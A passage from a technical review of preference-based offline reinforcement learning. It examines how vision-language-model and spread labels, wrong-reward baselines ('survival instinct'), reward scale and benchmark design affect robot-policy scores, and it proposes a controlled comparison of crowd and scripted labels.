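An error rate of 20% to 30% is within the range that earlier studies report for people. But Luu and colleagues collected no human labels for these pairs, so nobody knows whether people would have chosen the same label as Gemini or the ground truth when the two differed. The paper cites a 2024 version of Gemini, and a current model might do better.

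### Posture, context and fine motion

A single frame can show that an ant has flipped over or that a hopper is lying on the ground. A vision-language model could plausibly rate such clips lower, and it might also detect that a car left its lane to pass a stopped vehicle. PLARE's experiments don't test these abilities, because all four simulated tasks involve moving an object to the right place.

Fine motion is a more obvious weakness. In a four-second walker clip, three frames would be two seconds apart, so a brief slip or a limp could fall between them. Luu and colleagues tried up to 30 frames per clip, but the queries were much slower. This weakness is also untested in locomotion, and it comes partly from the choice of frames.

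Some human labels may still be necessary. *Preference VLM* (2025) found that a reward model performed poorly when trained on labels from an unadapted vision-language model. Filtering those labels by how well they fit the reward model's predictions amplified the errors. Adapting the vision-language model with what the paper describes as human feedback produced policies comparable to or better than those from other methods, with up to 50% fewer annotations.

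### Progress along a demonstration

Demonstrations can also replace preference labels. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, compare a robot's video with recordings of an expert doing the same task. A progress score rises as the robot passes through the stages of the demonstration in the right order, at whatever speed. If $p_t$ is the score at step $t$, a clip that covers steps $t+1$ to $t+L$ is worth

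$$p_{t+L} - p_t$$

and the clip with the larger gain gets the preference. The method discards pairs with nearly equal gains.

Subtracting the starting score matters because adding up $p_t$ over the clip instead would favour clips from late in an attempt, even if the robot did nothing useful in them. In the simplest task, lifting an object, policies trained with summed scores succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 97% for policies trained with gains. The difference is the same as that between an ant being near its target and moving towards it.

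The researchers used these labels to improve policies already trained on demonstrations. In tasks with a detailed reward, the results mostly matched those from scripted labels. They were better in two tasks with sparse rewards, which the researchers attribute to the sparse reward treating many different clips almost alike. Machine labels can therefore capture progress before success, which people notice and a sparse reward misses. However, the method assumes that progress mostly runs in one direction, so it may misjudge a robot that has to back up before continuing. It also rewards only what the demonstrator did, so its labels can't favor a better way of doing the task.

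### Spreading ten labels by video similarity

VOTP (Luu et al., 2026), which nearly matched the task reward in locomotion with ten labels per dataset, uses existing preferences to label new pairs. It first passes every clip through S3D, a network trained on videos of everyday human activities, which turns each clip into a list of numbers. Clips with similar content should get similar lists. For each new pair, VOTP then determines which clip looks more like the preferred clips and which more like the rejected ones.

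It does this with optimal transport, the problem of moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Ten labelled pairs contain 20 clips, and each holds 1/20 of the total weight. Each of the two new clips, X and Y, has to receive half of the total. The cost of moving weight is the distance between the lists of numbers, so a labelled clip tends to send most of its weight to the new clip it resembles more. If $\mu_{wX}$ is the weight that clip $w$ sends to X, the score for preferring X is proportional to

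$$\sum_{(w,l)} \left(\mu_{wX}\,\mu_{lY} - \mu_{wY}\,\mu_{lX}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs, with $w$ the preferred clip and $l$ the rejected one.

Suppose there is only one labelled pair, so each of its clips has a weight of 0.5. The preferred clip sends 0.4 to X and 0.1 to Y, and the rejected clip sends 0.1 to X and 0.4 to Y. The score is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15, so VOTP labels X as preferred. This score is 60% of the maximum possible, 0.25. VOTP drops pairs whose scores are too close to zero, and in the simulated tasks the threshold is between 15% and 45% of the maximum.

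VOTP's spread labels agreed with the script on 90% to 99% of pairs in three locomotion datasets, excluding ties. In the four MetaWorld tasks, agreement was 93% for the door, 97% for the drawer, 95% for the plate and 67% for sweeping. Except in sweeping, these figures are far higher than Gemini's 70% to 81%. The comparison favours VOTP, because its ten original labels came from the script and it can drop uncertain pairs. Still, it suggests that ten examples can convey a criterion more precisely than one sentence does.

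Luu and colleagues also replaced S3D with networks trained on still images. The video networks generally gave better policies, particularly on the walker and door tasks. This is indirect evidence that motion matters to the labels, and it gives reason to doubt that three frames are enough for a walking robot.

### Keeping only confident predictions

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) generates new clips, whereas VOTP takes its new pairs from the recordings. LEASE trains networks on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the policy then acts inside this learned simulation to produce the clips. Three reward networks, fitted to the original labels, predict which of two generated clips is better.

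On locomotion tasks, LEASE keeps a pair only if the networks' average probability for the chosen clip is above 85% and the standard deviation of their predictions is below 5 or 8 percentage points, depending on the learner. For example, predictions of 88%, 90% and 92% pass both tests, but predictions of 70%, 95% and 99% vary too much to pass the second, even though they average 88%.

In three robot-hand datasets, the filter raised the accuracy of the predicted labels only slightly, from 85.4% to 87.4%. But in locomotion, a reward model trained on all the predictions, without the filter, was less accurate than one trained on the original labels alone.

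The original labels were for the first 100 of the 2,000 pairs per dataset in *Uni-RLHF*. The locomotion labels were crowdsourced, and the robot hand labels were scripted. The table gives average scores for six locomotion datasets, calculated from the individual results.

| Learner | 2,000 crowd labels | 100 crowd labels | 100 crowd labels with LEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
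| IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.0 |

With CQL, LEASE recovered nearly all of the performance lost by using fewer labels, but most of the gain came from walker2d-medium-expert, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6 and varied widely between runs. With IQL, it recovered very little. On hopper-medium-expert, for example, IQL scored 94.3 with 2,000 labels and about 56 with 100, with or without LEASE. Liu and colleagues think the generated clips were too alike in datasets like this one to improve the reward model.

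The filter may also miss mistakes that the workers made consistently, because all three networks learned from the same 100 labels.

### Scoring similarity to preferred behaviour

SARA, the method that groups preferred and rejected clips, doesn't label new pairs at all. It needs 100 to 500 labelled pairs, from which it learns a single list of numbers, $z_p$, that summarises the preferred group. During training, it splits each group at random into two halves. It then adjusts the network so that the summaries of two halves of the same group come out similar and those of different groups come out different. The reward at step $t$ is

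$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p)$$

where $z_t$ summarises the behaviour up to that step. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

One odd label has little effect on the summary of a whole group. In the human labels for hopper-medium-replay, some clips were labeled "preferred" although they had earned little task reward. Rajaram and colleagues found that SARA placed these clips far from $z_p$, even though it did not use the task reward. They treat this as robustness to poor examples, which is reasonable if the labels were mistakes or if a bad clip was preferred to a worse one. But a person may also have preferred such a clip for a good reason that applied to few other clips, and SARA would give little weight to that judgment too.

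Rajaram and colleagues report correlation with the task reward, but that can't settle this question, because a reward that captured something extra in the human labels might correlate less. A higher correlation also doesn't guarantee a better policy. On hopper-medium-expert without added errors, SARA's reward had a correlation of 0.55 with the task reward and Preference Transformer's had −0.09, yet Preference Transformer's policies scored higher on average, 89.6 against 80.5.

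### Rare qualities and copied errors

Spreading can only extend judgments that appear in the original labels. Suppose 5% of clips show a robot limping. Ten random pairs contain 20 clips, and the chance that none of them shows a limp is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In that case, the original labels would contain no direct information about limping, however many pairs VOTP added. With 100 pairs, at least one limp is almost certain to appear, but it may not determine which clip is preferred in any pair.

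A wrong label also matters more when a method generates thousands of new labels from only a few, since one error in ten affects a tenth of the evidence. SARA still performed well when 20% of its labels were wrong, but it started with at least 100 pairs. Luu and colleagues did not add errors to VOTP's ten labels, although its average score over seven datasets fell only from 78.6 to 75.5 when people, rather than a script, supplied the labels.

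That small drop shows that human labels can work as a starting point, but not that the spread labels keep what people noticed, because the score measures the task reward. Researchers could test this directly by spreading 100 of the crowd labels from *Uni-RLHF* and comparing the results with the other 1,900, especially on pairs where the crowd and the script disagree. If the spread labels matched the crowd's on those pairs, the human criterion would have survived, but if they matched the script's, spreading would have kept only the obvious part of human judgment and lost the part that justifies paying for human labels.

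On a real robot arm, Luu and colleagues spread five human labels for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. Compared with using only the original labels, this raised successes in ten trials from five to eight for the banana and from five to seven for the drawer. Differences this small could be due to chance. Both tasks also have an obvious goal, so they don't test whether a few labels can convey a preference about how the robot moves.

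## What an offline benchmark score can show about labels

On some datasets, a policy can score well without any useful labels. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline learners on three wrong rewards: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the task reward with its sign reversed. On hopper-medium, a cautious learner called ATAC scored 84.8 with the task reward, 94.0 with zero, 92.3 with random numbers and 91.5 with the reversed reward. If ATAC were trained on crowd labels for this dataset, even a score as high as 90 would not be evidence that the labels were good.

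The scale of a reward can also change a score by more than 100 points, regardless of the labels. The benchmark usually scores policies with the same task reward that the script uses to make its labels, so a policy can score lower because it does what human labelers prefer.

### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues explain their result with a small grid that contains a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1. A recording stops when the agent touches the lava. Otherwise it runs to a time limit, except that an agent on the key can stay there forever. The learner treats anything the recordings don't cover as the worst case, and it penalizes rarely recorded steps.

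As a simplified illustration, suppose the learner plans 20 steps ahead, counts −1 for each step without data, and has recordings that time out after 10 steps. The three kinds of path then have these values:

| Path | Zero reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the lava at step 4 | −16 | −15 |
| Wanders until the time limit | −10 | −10 |
| Reaches the key and stays | 0 | −1 |

Reaching the key is the best choice in both columns, even though the reversed reward penalises it. In the actual experiment, all three wrong rewards led to the same policy, which reached the key. A policy that imitated the recordings failed.

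Li and colleagues call the learner's tendency to stay within the recordings its survival instinct. It helps only if the recordings have a positive data bias, meaning that policies that stay within them also tend to do the task well. The grid recordings have this bias because the bad ones are the short ones.

Li and colleagues' theorem has three main conditions. The recordings must cover what an optimal policy would do, the learner must be cautious enough, and the data must be positively biased for the wrong reward. When these hold, the learned policy comes close to the best possible return under the true reward and rarely goes outside what the recordings cover. The remaining gap shrinks with more data and more caution. They prove that ATAC and several other learners are cautious in the required sense, but their proofs don't cover IQL or CQL.

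The hopper and walker recordings end when the robot falls, so longer recordings have higher returns in most of these datasets. The medium-replay recordings have less of this bias because they come from many policies and offer many ways to stay within the data. The halfcheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate their quality.

### IQL and CQL with wrong rewards

The table gives the normalized scores that Li and colleagues report for the nine locomotion datasets in *Uni-RLHF*, averaged over ten runs. The wrong rewards appear in the order zero, random, reversed.

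| Dataset | Imitation | IQL, task reward | IQL, wrong rewards | CQL, task reward | CQL, wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-m | 53.3 | 57.4 | 53.1 / 59.0 / 63.0 | 85.0 | 55.0 / 36.9 / 89.0 |
| hopper-m-r | 26.7 | 61.0 | 16.5 / 1.5 / 3.5 | 79.7 | 1.9 / 7.6 / 5.8 |
| hopper-m-e | 53.6 | 109.2 | 52.8 / 60.5 / 94.5 | 88.8 | 49.7 / 60.7 / 88.6 |
| walker2d-m | 68.1 | 78.4 | 62.8 / 72.0 / 53.3 | 81.4 | 2.0 / 1.2 / 14.5 |
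| walker2d-m-r | 19.3 | 57.7 | 15.5 / 3.2 / 0.2 | 74.1 | 0.5 / −0.2 / 0.2 |
| walker2d-m-e | 103.0 | 111.0 | 106.2 / 71.5 / 70.7 | 109.3 | 0.8 / 0.1 / 28.0 |
| halfcheetah-m | 42.2 | 50.0 | 39.3 / 42.3 / 34.7 | 57.2 | 43.2 / 43.5 / 42.7 |
| halfcheetah-m-r | 35.9 | 43.7 | 36.1 / 35.3 / 18.1 | 48.2 | 34.2 / 33.1 / 32.4 |
| halfcheetah-m-e | 67.9 | 94.8 | 56.5 / 70.8 / 37.9 | 75.2 | 81.2 / 69.6 / 42.4 |
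| Average | 52.2 | 73.7 | 48.8 / 46.2 / 41.8 | 77.7 | 29.8 / 28.1 / 38.2 |

On average, the reward affects both learners' scores considerably. But on walker2d-medium-expert, IQL lost less than five points when every reward was set to zero, so scores there would differ little between good labels and uninformative ones. On hopper-medium, both learners scored higher with the reversed reward than with the true one.

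IQL should amount to imitation when every reward is zero, because its estimates of Q and V should both settle at zero, and the policy then copies every recorded action with equal weight. The zero-reward scores are close to the imitation scores on several datasets, though not all. They are therefore better evidence of how well imitation performs than of survival instinct.

Some *Uni-RLHF* scores are close to these baselines. On halfcheetah-medium, CQL scored 43.4 with crowd labels and 43.9 with scripted ones (small network), close to the 42.7 to 43.5 it reached with wrong rewards. IQL scored 47.0 with scripted labels but only 43.3 with crowd labels, which is close to the imitation score, so the crowd-trained policy may have learned little beyond copying the recordings. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different code, and their CQL scores with the task reward differ by ten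 points on this dataset.

On walker2d-medium-replay, IQL with the small network scored 67 to 69 with either crowdsourced or scripted labels. This was far above the scores for both imitation and the wrong rewards, so both sets of labels very probably contained useful information on this dataset.

### Missing falls and tuned settings

Li and colleagues removed the steps in which the robot falls whenever they used a wrong reward, because otherwise falling would itself count as staying within the recordings. This seriously complicates the wrong-reward scores for the hopper and the walker.

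They also ran the true reward without the falls, and both learners did much worse. These are the averages over the six hopper and walker datasets:

| Learner | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls removed | Wrong rewards, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 79.1 | 32.5 | 44.6 to 51.2 |
| CQL | 86.4 | 16.7 | 17.7 to 37.7 |

On the same data, the wrong rewards did better than the right one. The lack of falls in the data may explain much of the drop in performance that wrong rewards seem to cause in the larger table. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes less stable without steps that end an episode.

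The label comparisons presumably kept the falls, so a learned reward that is negative at most steps could favor falling early. The experiments with wrong rewards rule out this failure by design, so they can't show what IQL would score with a useless reward in Yuan and colleagues' set-up.

The halfcheetah never falls, so its results avoid the problem. Over its three datasets, IQL averaged 62.8 with the task reward, about 14 points more than the 48.7 for imitation. IQL's scores with the wrong rewards ranged from 30.2 to 49.5.

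Li and colleagues also tuned the learners separately for each dataset and reward. They tried up to four settings, kept the one with the best task-reward score in two trial runs, and then started ten new runs. Learners trained on a wrong reward therefore benefited somewhat from the correct one. Someone without access to the task reward could not choose the settings this way.

To summarise how far the data favour good behaviour, they propose this estimate:

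$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\left(J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}}),\ 0\right)}$$

Here $J^*$ is the estimated best return, and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on the wrong rewards. If we use normalized scores and set $J^*$ to 100, hopper-medium has a bias of 100 / 8.5, or about 12, with ATAC, but only 2.1 with IQL. The bias depends on both the dataset and the learner, so a study of labels would have to calculate it for the learner it uses.

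### Screening datasets with trivial rewards

Shin and colleagues had noticed the problem earlier and used trivial rewards to decide which datasets were worth using. They trained AWR, a learner that copies recorded actions with weights much as IQL does, on 17 D4RL datasets. Each dataset got its true reward, a reward of zero, and a constant equal to its average reward. They then calculated how much of the score depended on the reward:

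$$\text{degradation} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{true} - \text{best alternative}}{\text{true} - \text{worst alternative}}$$

A negative result counts as zero. The alternatives are the two trivial rewards and a column called "random", which seems to be a random policy's score, since it is the same for every dataset of a given robot. In the small maze, the true reward scored 104.4, the best alternative 56.5 and the worst 49.5, so the degradation was (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or 87%.

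They kept five datasets, using a threshold of 20%:

| Dataset | Degradation |
|---|---|
| Small point-robot maze | 87.3% |
| Medium point-robot maze | 86.3% |
| Merging traffic, random recordings | 57.7% |
| Kitchen tasks, complete recordings | 25.0% |
| Halfcheetah, random recordings | 20.0% |

The case for the kitchen dataset is weak. Its printed score is 0.3 with both the true reward and a reward of zero, so the 25% figure depends on digits lost to rounding.

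The screening included six of the nine locomotion datasets in *Uni-RLHF*, all but the three for the walker, and none passed. The highest degradation was 11.4%, on halfcheetah-medium-expert. It was zero on hopper-medium-replay, although IQL in the later experiments scored 61.0 with the true reward and no more than 16.5 with a wrong one. The missing falls may explain part of that contrast, but the learner matters too, because a learner that fails with the true reward will make any dataset look insensitive to rewards. AWR earned a return of only 670 with the true reward on halfcheetah-medium-expert, compared with 4,096 on halfcheetah-medium.

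Scores above 100% of the true reward's score are also easy to misread in such cases. On halfcheetah-expert, an agent trained with a reward learned from a modest number of scripted comparisons scored 176% of what it scored with the true reward. But a constant reward also beat the true reward there, so the agent may have learned nothing from the comparisons.

Datasets that pass the screening give more informative results. Shin and colleagues asked six people to teach an agent a goal in the medium maze, and the best version of their method scored 122.6. Agents trained with the true reward scored 134.6, compared with 30.5 for a constant reward and 34.5 for zero reward. Imitation could not have produced most of the 122.6, so the human labels must have been useful.

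They also designed tasks in which one dataset has to support opposite preferences. In one, a cart carries a pole that can swing all the way round, and the recordings come from random movements. The figures are the average number of steps, out of 200, that showed the desired behaviour:

| Preferred behaviour | Recordings | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Swing it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
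| Swing it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

Survival instinct can't explain these results, because the recordings stay the same while the pole changes direction. This seems to me the neatest kind of evidence that a reward learned from comparisons has an effect, and it doesn't require wrong-reward runs.

Robot-arm tasks may also need screening. Li and colleagues trained IQL to open a door in MetaWorld, and it succeeded 94% of the time with the true reward, 86% with zero reward and 92% with the reversed reward. They had changed the simulator so that recordings ended at success, which gave the data a length bias. Recordings from the original simulator all last 500 steps and generally lack this bias. In the 2025 study of Gemini's labels, also in MetaWorld, training with ground-truth labels beat imitation by 27.5 percentage points at opening a door, so labels could improve results on that dataset.

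### Why the pen scores jump by 140 points

On recordings of an expert robot hand turning a pen, Yuan and colleagues report these scores for the task reward and for labels with the small network:

| Learner | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 128.1 | 132.9 | 120.2 |
| CQL | −1.4 | 138.3 | 121.1 |
| TD3BC | 122.5 | 14.4 | 11.5 |

CQL scored 140 points higher with scripted labels than with the task reward, while TD3BC scored 108 points lower. Whether the labels appear much better or much worse than the task reward therefore depends on which algorithm is tested.

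Scale is a plausible reason for CQL's result. Its loss adds a penalty $P$, which is roughly proportional to the Q-values, to a squared error $E$. Suppose every reward becomes $c$ times as large, and Q grows by the same factor. With a penalty weight of α, the loss becomes

$$\alpha c P + \tfrac{1}{2} c^2 E = c^2\left(\frac{\alpha}{c} P + \tfrac{1}{2} E\right)$$

In CQL, making the rewards 20 times as large has about the same effect as dividing the penalty weight by 20. If the pen's task reward is much larger than the small network's rewards, which lie between −1 and 1, CQL is far less conservative with the task reward than with labels at the same penalty weight. Being too little conservative is especially risky with expert recordings, which contain few alternatives to the expert's actions.

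This is an inference from the form of the loss, and the published scores don't test it. A simple check would be to divide the task reward by a constant and rerun CQL. Reward scale can't easily explain TD3BC's failure, because TD3BC divides its Q-values by their average size before combining them with the imitation term.

The reward model also affects the scale of the rewards. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a 99% probability to a choice when the two clips' reward sums differ by about 5. Over the 50 steps of a robot-hand clip, the small network can produce that gap with rewards that differ by 0.1 per step. Preference Transformer uses weights that add up to 1, so its rewards must differ by about 5 per step to give the same probability, which is 50 times as much. For locomotion clips of 200 steps, the difference would have to be 200 times as large. Unless someone rescales the rewards, replacing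 one model with the other changes both how the model represents human judgment and how strongly the learner responds to the rewards.

Labelling mistakes can also shrink the scale of the learned reward. If labellers choose the better of two similar clips 95% of the time, the clips' fitted reward sums should differ by ln 19, or 2.9. If they choose it 75% of the time, the difference falls to ln 3, or 1.1, although the ranking is still right. At a typical setting, IQL gives an action with an advantage (Q − V) of 0.5 about 4.5 times the weight of an average action. If the advantage shrinks in the same proportion as the reward sums, that factor falls to about 1.7, and the policy moves closer to plain imitation. Crowd labels could lower the score on halfcheetah-medium in this way, and multiplying the learned reward by a constant might recover some of the loss.

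### Sparse rewards and separate runs

A learned reward can also be denser than the task reward, which in the ant mazes is zero everywhere except at the target. In the U-shaped maze with diverse recordings, TD3BC scored 44.8 with the task reward and 73.2 with scripted labels. As may have happened in Pong, the fitted model could have rewarded progress towards success, which would make the task easier to learn.

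The task-reward column may also come from a separate set of experiments. Yuan and colleagues report three runs per result and 100 evaluations in the ant mazes. If each evaluation is one attempt, a success rate averaged over three runs must be a multiple of a third of a percentage point. But all 18 ant maze scores for the task reward are multiples of a quarter of a point, such as 54.25 and 65.75, which would fit four runs. Most of the scores for learned rewards don't follow this pattern. If the experiments were separate, other settings could have differed too.

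This makes comparisons between labels and the task reward less reliable than comparisons between crowd and scripted labels. But differences in scale can also affect the latter, because two sets of labels can produce rewards of different sizes even with the same reward model.

### Losing points for a better gait

Suppose two hoppers stay up for 1,000 steps, one at a speed of 2.5 with a twisted gait and the other at 2.2 with a normal gait. The task reward ignores gait. At each step, it adds the hopper's speed to a bonus of 1 for staying up and subtracts a negligible penalty for effort, so the hoppers earn 3,500 and 3,200. If a random policy earns 0 and an expert earns 3,500, their normalized scores are 100 for the twisted gait and 91 for the normal one.

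If everyone who watches the hoppers prefers the second one, the labels that produced it worked as intended, even though it scores nine points lower. That difference is larger than the gap between the average scores for crowd and scripted labels with IQL in any of the three groups of D4RL tasks. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but readers can't tell from their tables how often it occurred. Crowd labels may lead to lower scores because the labelers made mistakes, preferred different behavior, or both.

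The benchmark score uses the same criterion as the scripted labels, so any mismatch between that criterion and human preferences would put crowd labels at a disadvantage. Such a mismatch is therefore unlikely to explain why crowd labels beat scripted ones on hopper-medium with Preference Transformer, although chance and scale remain possible explanations.

Yuan and colleagues used five human judges instead of a score to assess how human-like a walker was. If the judges had guessed, all five would have picked the most human-like of the three clips 0.4% of the time, and at least four would have picked the least human-like one about 5% of the time.

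The judges could clearly tell these clips apart, and they mostly agreed with the settings. But there were only three clips, and more judges would not have made up for that, since another recording at the same setting might look different. The test also shows only that the policy followed its humanness setting. It didn't include a policy trained on scripted labels, so it can't show whether human labels produced a more human-like walk than a good formula would have. Driving success rates also don't depend on the task reward, but the researchers had included success in the workers' instructions.

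### A test that could separate the explanations

A better comparison could start from the crowd labels that already exist. For each dataset, it would train policies in eight ways, with the same learner:

| Training signal | What it helps to determine |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | How far the recordings get without a reward |
| Zero reward | Whether the learner's caution adds anything to imitation |
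| Labels shuffled among the pairs | What a reward model contributes when its labels are meaningless |
| Crowd labels reversed | Whether the direction of the preferences matters |
| Task reward | What the benchmark's own criterion achieves |
| Labels from summed task reward | What changes when the reward comes from comparisons |
| Labels from a script with the workers' criteria | What the written instructions contribute |
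| Crowd labels | What human judgment adds to those instructions |

Shuffling the labels gives a better baseline than replacing the rewards with random numbers, because it keeps the reward model and removes only the information in the labels. If shuffled or reversed labels score about as well as real ones on a dataset, results on that dataset should not count as evidence for either crowdsourced or scripted labels.

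The researchers would also have to match the rewards. They could subtract the mean of each non-zero reward, divide by its standard deviation, and add the same constant in every condition. The constant matters for the hopper and the walker because it sets the value of staying upright. Repeating the comparison at two or three scales would show whether the ranking of the labels depends on scale. They should keep the falls in every condition and tune each one the same amount.

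Three runs are too few to compare the two kinds of labels reliably. On hopper-medium-replay, IQL's scores had a standard deviation of 14.3 with scripted labels and 6.1 with crowd labels (small network). If those figures are typical, detecting a true difference of ten points four times out of five would take about 19 runs per condition. Each run should use a separately fitted reward model, so that one bad fit can't determine the result. Splitting the 2,000 labels into several sets, by worker if the records allow it, would also give some idea of how much the result depends on which labels are used.

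Li and colleagues report about 5.5 hours per run on a cloud machine. Eight conditions with 20 runs each would take roughly 880 machine-hours per dataset and learner, which is practical for a few datasets but not for all of those in *Uni-RLHF*. It makes sense to start with datasets where the reward clearly matters and the two criteria disagree, such as the left turn in the driving simulator.

Finally, people who took no part in the labelling should compare pairs of clips from the trained policies, without knowing which labels each policy was trained on. Detecting a 60:40 preference with the same reliability takes about 190 independent comparisons, with clips from many different runs. The judges should say separately which agent does the task better and which moves more naturally. If they prefer the crowd-trained policies despite their lower scores, the benchmark leaves out something people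 value. If they prefer the higher-scoring script-trained policies, the simpler explanation is that the crowd labels were worse.
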